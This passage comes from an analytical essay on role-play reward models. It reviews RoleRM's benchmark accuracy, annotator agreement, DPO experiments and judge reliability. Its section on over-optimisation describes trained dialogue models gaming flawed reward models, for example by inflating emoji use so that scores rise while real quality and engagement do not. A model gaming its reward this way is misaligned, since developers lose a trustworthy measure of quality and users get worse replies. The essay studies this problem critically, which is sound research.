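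Region tuning makes it harder for the model to keep widely separated peaks. The paper gives each reply one quality label, even though six experts took part in the role-play annotation. If the confession's label is "good", training moves the 38 per cent of its probability near rating 3 into the 7-to-9 region. The distribution can still show uncertainty within that region, but it no longer reflects the minority's low opinion.

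Developers could keep the minority's opinion by training on every expert's label. If four experts call a reply good and two call it bad, and the model puts probability $m_g$ in the good region and $m_b$ in the bad region, the average loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{4}{6}\log m_g - \tfrac{2}{6}\log m_b$$

This is lowest when $m_g$ is two thirds and $m_b$ is one third, so training directly favors learning two peaks. To check whether the peaks reflect disagreement between readers, researchers could collect new individual ratings for replies outside the training set and compare their distribution with the model's prediction. They could also ask the same readers to rate the replies again, to rule out individual readers changing their ratings as the cause.

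## Whether better labels give better reward models and better dialogue

RoleRM gives the better reply the higher score 88.32 per cent of the time on RoleRMBench, the role-play test that Ding and colleagues built. They credit this to continuous preferences and consistent annotation. RoleRM's lead over other reward models is far too large to be chance, but several things besides the labels could have produced it. Ding and colleagues also didn't train a dialogue model on RoleRM's rewards, so their results don't show whether such a model would write better replies.

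### What RoleRMBench tests

The benchmark draws on the test and validation splits of four role-play collections. CoSER has 29,798 dialogues from 771 books, RoleMRC mixes role-play with instruction-following, and CharacterBench has 22,859 human-labelled samples in two languages. CharacterEval is a Chinese set of 1,785 conversations from novels and scripts. Ding and colleagues kept the existing labels for collections that already had preference pairs and used DeepSeek-V3.1 to generate alternative replies for the others.

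Each test item has a character profile, a conversation and two candidates for the last message. Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in natural language processing, compared the candidates on seven role-play abilities and on HelpSteer's five general qualities. They kept a pair only if the chosen reply was better on at least one dimension and no worse on the others, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. From one pool of 1,000 pairs, an automatic filter kept 713 and the annotators kept 172.

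This rule excludes trade-offs like the one between Radek's two replies. The test therefore measures how well a reward model recognises a reply that is better in every respect, not whether it balances fidelity and plot well.

These are the accuracies of four of the models, in per cent:

| Ability | A good reply | Pairs (inferred) | RoleRM | InternLM2-20B-reward | GPT-4o | CharacterRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
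| Narrative | Opens, advances or joins up the story | 54 | 90.7 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 59.3 |
| Multi-turn coherence | Fits what came earlier | 63 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Role consistency | Keeps the character's identity and tone | 71 | 80.3 | 67.6 | 66.9 | 56.3 |
| Instruction following | Obeys, or refuses in character | 50 | 94.0 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Scene transition | Changes time or place smoothly | 66 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 66.7 |
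| Safety | Avoids unsafe content without breaking the scene | 59 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| Attractiveness | Holds the user's interest | 68 | 88.2 | 75.0 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| Reported average | | 431 | 88.32 | 70.58 | 69.12 | 61.11 |

GPT-5 averaged 67.55 per cent. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs per ability, so the counts in the table are inferred from the percentages. For example, RoleRM's 90.74 per cent on narrative is 49 of 54 pairs. Nearly all the other scores also correspond to whole or half numbers of pairs out of these totals. The half numbers appear for language-model judges, whose verdict counts as a tie if it changes when the two replies swap places. If the total of 431 is right, the pool of 1,000 was only part of the starting material, because the researchers would have needed about 2,500 pairs to end up with 431 at the same survival rate.

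### How large the lead is

Ding and colleagues report an improvement of "over 24%" over the best open-source baseline. This is a relative gain, since 88.32 is about 1.25 times the baseline's 70.58. The absolute difference is 17.7 percentage points.

With 431 pairs, sampling error is about 3 points either way for RoleRM and 4 for InternLM2. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 23 points. RoleRM's lead is therefore secure on pairs of this kind, but it is unclear which model comes second. Some of the reported averages don't quite match the seven scores they are based on, and recalculating puts InternLM2 level with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 70.9.

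Scores on single abilities are much less certain. RoleRM scored 94 per cent on instruction following, with an interval of about 84 to 98, and 80 per cent on role consistency, with an interval of about 70 to 88. If RoleRM were equally accurate on all seven abilities, its scores would still vary this much about one time in six. In the paper's results, the 17 open-source models differ more on instruction following, one of the less subjective abilities, than on attractiveness (standard deviations of 11 and 9 points). The paper nevertheless says that attractiveness shows the largest variance across models, and links this to human disagreement.

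People disagree with the intended answer on only 2.8 per cent of the paraphrased pairs, so a human judge would score about 97 per cent. Most of RoleRM's remaining errors therefore come from missing distinctions that people recognize, rather than from differences in taste.

### Why the lead doesn't single out the labels

The most obvious alternative explanation for RoleRM's higher score is its role-play data, since most of the models it was compared with were trained mainly on general instructions. The Skywork model with the same base and much of the same general data scored 36 points lower, but that gap could come from the topic of RoleRM's remaining data, the way people labelled them, or both.

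CharacterRM, the reward model introduced with CharacterEval, is the only model compared with RoleRM that specialises in role-play. It scored 61 per cent, which shows that specialising isn't enough. However, CharacterEval is a Chinese benchmark, so CharacterRM may have been at a disadvantage on English dialogue. It also differs from RoleRM in too many ways to serve as a control.

RoleRM also had an advantage because its training data came from the same four collections as the test, and its annotators ranked replies by the same seven abilities. Ding and colleagues kept the training and test examples separate, but the two sets could still share characters or books. Such overlap could matter a good deal, since Fang and colleagues' consistency reward model was 10 points less accurate on new characters than on familiar ones.

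The reported versions differ only in how the researchers split the rankings, filtered them and added data, so none isolates the effect of label format. Testing the claim about continuous preferences would require the same annotators to judge the same replies in several formats, such as a single choice, a strength label and a full ranking. Researchers would then train one model on each format, with equal annotation time, and test every model on dialogue from a source not used in training.

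How far general reward models fall short on role-play depends on which test provides the comparison. Ding and colleagues take these models' modest scores as evidence that role-play is unusually hard for them, and put the best open-source models 10 to 15 points below their level on factual and safety tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that InternLM2-20B-reward scores 90.2 per cent on RewardBench, where contamination of training data is a known problem, but only 61 to 63 per cent on three other general tests. It scores higher on RoleRMBench, at 71 per cent, than on those three. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B has nearly the lowest RewardBench score in the comparison and the highest on a test of human preferences. Accuracy on one set of pairs is thus a poor guide to accuracy on another, even before a reward model is used to train a dialogue model.

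### Does agreement between annotators help?

Better evidence on consistent labels comes from companion chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators saw a character description, a conversation and two replies, and chose the more engaging reply. Meta used these labels to train Bradley–Terry reward models with 70 billion parameters.

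In one experiment, three people judged every pair, and the researchers built three training sets from the answers. One kept only the pairs on which all three agreed, one kept every label including the contradictory ones, and one kept a single randomly chosen label per pair. They trained two designs on each set. The pointwise model scores each reply separately, as RoleRM does, and the pairwise model reads both replies together. Accuracy is in per cent:

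| Training labels | Pointwise, one random label as the answer | Pointwise, unanimous pairs | Pairwise, one random label as the answer | Pairwise, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these pairs | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All labels | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One random label | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

Training on unanimous pairs gave no clear advantage. On the unanimous test, the pointwise model did just as well when trained on one random label per pair, and the pairwise model was only 0.4 points worse. This is a fairer test of consistency than the RoleRM filtering because the judgments all came from the same pool of pairs. But the unanimous set must have been smaller, so each of its labels may have been more useful. The paper reports neither repeated runs nor the number of test pairs, so a benefit of a point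 or two could have gone unnoticed.

Agreement mattered more in the test data. When three people split two to one, one of their labels picked at random matches the majority two thirds of the time, so even a perfect predictor of the majority would score only 67 per cent on those pairs. Including them makes any improvement look smaller. The pointwise models gained about 4 points on unanimous pairs but at most 1.2 when the answer was a randomly picked label. Nie and colleagues conclude that developers need several reviews per pair for evaluation but can train on single ones. That seems right for detecting progress, but a test of unanimous pairs, like RoleRMBench, leaves out the replies that divide people.

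The experiment weakens the case that consistent labels were decisive for RoleRM. Ding and colleagues saw steadier training after filtering, which is compatible with Nie and colleagues' result if filtering steadies training without much improving the final model. The tasks also differ. Picking the more engaging of two chat replies is simpler than ranking five replies against a profile, and a full ranking probably contains more careless errors for filtering to remove.

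### What better rewards did for dialogue models

Fang and colleagues did train dialogue models. They took 6,864 role-play contexts, half in Chinese and half in English, each with replies from six language models. Their reward models scored the replies, and these scores supplied the preferences for DPO. They repeated this with plain Bradley–Terry rewards, with the adaptive margin, and with self-evolution added, for dialogue models of 7 and 32 billion parameters:

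| Dialogue model | Rewards used in DPO | CharacterEval | RolePlayEval, Chinese | RolePlayEval, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.25 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain Bradley–Terry | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive margin | 3.58 | 3.87 | 3.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Margin and self-evolution | 3.58 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 3.31 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Plain Bradley–Terry | 3.51 | 3.98 | 4.04 |
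| Qwen2.5-32B | Adaptive margin | 3.73 | 4.05 | 4.08 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Margin and self-evolution | 3.75 | 4.07 | 4.10 |

The adaptive margin beat plain Bradley–Terry rewards in all six comparisons, which is the best evidence here that a better reward model gives better dialogue. The size of the gain varied by benchmark. On CharacterEval, the margin raised the smaller model's score from 3.26 to 3.58. On RolePlayEval, it mostly reversed the decline caused by the plain rewards, returning the model to its level before training.

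RolePlayEval has 400 samples per language, and GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 to 5. The paper reports no error bars. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, an average over 400 is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the gains of 0.02 to 0.05 from self-evolution could easily be noise. Some scores also fell, which the averages don't show. English empathy in the smaller model dropped from 3.90 to 3.65 with plain rewards and stayed there with the full method. Fang and colleagues trained reward models only for knowledge consistency and attractiveness, so the rewards did not directly penalize a loss of empathy.

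The plain Bradley–Terry reward models agreed with human labels only about 56 per cent of the time. Training with them changed the 7B dialogue model's CharacterEval score little but raised the 32B model's by 0.20, which is more than such weak rewards should achieve. Evidently the reward model's accuracy is not the only thing that affects the result. The two dialogue models also differed in training method as well as size, since Fang and colleagues updated all the weights of the 7B model but only a small set of added weights in the 32B model.

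The replies could also explain part of the gain. One of the six models that generated them was ByteDance's role-play model, Doubao. Its latest version scored 3.59 on CharacterEval, the best result of any existing model in the comparison, and the 7B model reached 3.58 after training. A reward model that simply scored replies higher for resembling Doubao's style would also have pushed the dialogue model towards that style. Fang and colleagues could have checked this by running DPO on pairs in which the Doubao reply is always labelled as preferred.

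### Who judges the dialogue

Fang and colleagues don't say what scored the replies on CharacterEval. If they used CharacterRM, the gain of 0.32 means that a dialogue model trained with one reward model scored higher under another. CharacterRM was right on only 56 per cent of the attractiveness pairs in RoleRMBench, little better than guessing. Two reward models can both give higher scores to long replies or stage directions, even if readers don't prefer them. The smaller gains with GPT-4o as the judge are a reason to suspect a shared bias of this kind, although the two benchmarks also measure different qualities.

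Language-model judges also make many mistakes. In *CPO* (2025), a paper on training role-play models, five people labelled each of 200 pairs of conversations. The best of three judges, DeepSeek-R1, matched the human choice in 73.9 per cent of the pairs on which all five agreed, and accuracy fell as human agreement fell. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), which trains models to imitate social media influencers, reports a correlation of 0.56 between human and language-model scores, so one set of scores accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in the other. Averaging hundreds of replies in a benchmark partly cancels these errors, but it doesn't remove the effect of a judge's consistent preferences.

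Human comparisons avoid the problem if they include the right baselines. Fang and colleagues had five annotators compare their full 32B model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Doubao on 200 samples, and report clear wins over all three. This suggests the finished model was good, but not that the adaptive margin made it good, because the annotators never saw replies from the 32B model trained on plain Bradley–Terry rewards or from the model before DPO.

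*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) has the better design. Five PhD candidates compared its model with the untrained base model and with models trained by other reinforcement-learning methods. They preferred its model in 70 per cent of comparisons with the base model and in 55 to 60 per cent of those with the others. But the test used only 20 scenes, each played by three versions of the model. Even if those 60 cases were independent, each percentage would be uncertain by about 12 points either way. The improvement over the base model is convincing, but the advantage over other training methods may not be real.

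### When a higher reward stops meaning a better reply

If a reward model's errors were random, its pairwise accuracy would be a good guide to its usefulness. Suppose that true quality and the reward score both follow bell curves across replies, with correlation $\rho$. The share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

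An accuracy of 56 per cent corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of 0.19, 70 per cent to 0.59, and 88 per cent to 0.93. If a developer generates many replies and sends the one with the highest score, the average gain in quality is $\rho$ times the gain a perfect judge would achieve. On these assumptions, replacing InternLM2 with RoleRM would raise the gain from 59 to 93 per cent of a perfect judge's.

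Training breaks the assumptions because it pushes the dialogue model towards whatever the reward model overrates. The reward can then keep rising after quality has stopped improving, which is called over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to a reply's score for every emoji. If test replies rarely differ by more than one emoji, the error hardly affects accuracy. But reinforcement learning can add ten emojis to a reply and raise its score by 2 points, which might be more than the gap between a good reply from Radek and one in which he forgets where he works.

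A reward model trained on user conversations scored replies from the twelfth version of Meta's companion model higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons. Successful versions usually got 50 to 65 per cent. In the seven-day randomised experiment that followed, the share of users who engaged barely changed (up 0.05 per cent), and those who engaged did so 2.9 per cent less. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new version higher in only 43.7 per cent of comparisons. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

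Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 per cent, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The exact threshold rests on one bad version out of eight, which is too little evidence for other developers to adopt it. The gap between the reward models is probably the more useful signal, because two models trained on different conversations are less likely to overrate the same thing.

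The reward models also overstated progress when nothing had gone wrong. Across the versions before launch, they scored each new model higher than its predecessor in 53.6 to 57.6 per cent of comparisons, while human judges preferred the new model in only 50.2 to 52.5 per cent. The reward models were right about the direction of change, but the largest human margin over an even split was 2.5 points, about a third of the reward models' largest margin of 7.6. The developers needed the human comparisons to know how much to discount the reward scores.

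How well reward scores track human opinion also varies between reward models. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) compared reward scores with human ratings of a trained assistant's replies. Scores from an older reward model based on GPT-J tracked the ratings poorly, and scores from Starling-34B tracked them well. The researchers averaged the scores within five groups of replies per dataset, which smooths out errors on single replies, so even the Starling-34B result gives little evidence of how reliable a single score is.

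A second problem is that dialogue changes after the developers have trained the reward model. Meta collected new preference labels in batches from September to December 2024. Some annotators judged stored conversations, and others chatted with a character and judged each turn. The reward model trained on data up to September had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Type of conversation | September batch | October | November | December |
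|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Live chat | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Within a month, the reward model did no better than guessing on live chat. Retraining on all the batches brought its accuracy to 74.2 per cent on the December stored conversations and 66.9 per cent on live chat. Nie and colleagues attribute the weak live chat results to a greater shift in the conversations or a harder task. Annotators' tastes may also have drifted, though the guidelines hardly changed. RoleRM's 88 per cent, like the September score, was measured on replies similar to those in the model's training data. A dialogue model trained on RoleRM's rewards would soon produce replies that differ more from that data.

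Meta responded by keeping the training conversations close to what the current model produces. In one experiment, the researchers trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from the latest version's conversations and once on prompts from older versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6 per cent more engagement among active users and 1.6 per cent more people engaging. Replacing online DPO with a reinforcement-learning method that uses the scores of all the sampled replies raised the number of people engaging by 1.5 per cent. So choices that don't alter the preference labels can still noticeably change the finished model.

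Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4 per cent among active users. Unlike role-play benchmark scores, these figures come from real conversations, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward model either, because the releases also brought new fine-tuning data and, in two cases, image generation. Engagement isn't quite the same as quality, since people may keep talking because they enjoy a character or because every reply ends with a question. An annotator who ranks Radek's confession first because it keeps the scene moving is also rewarding something close to engagement.
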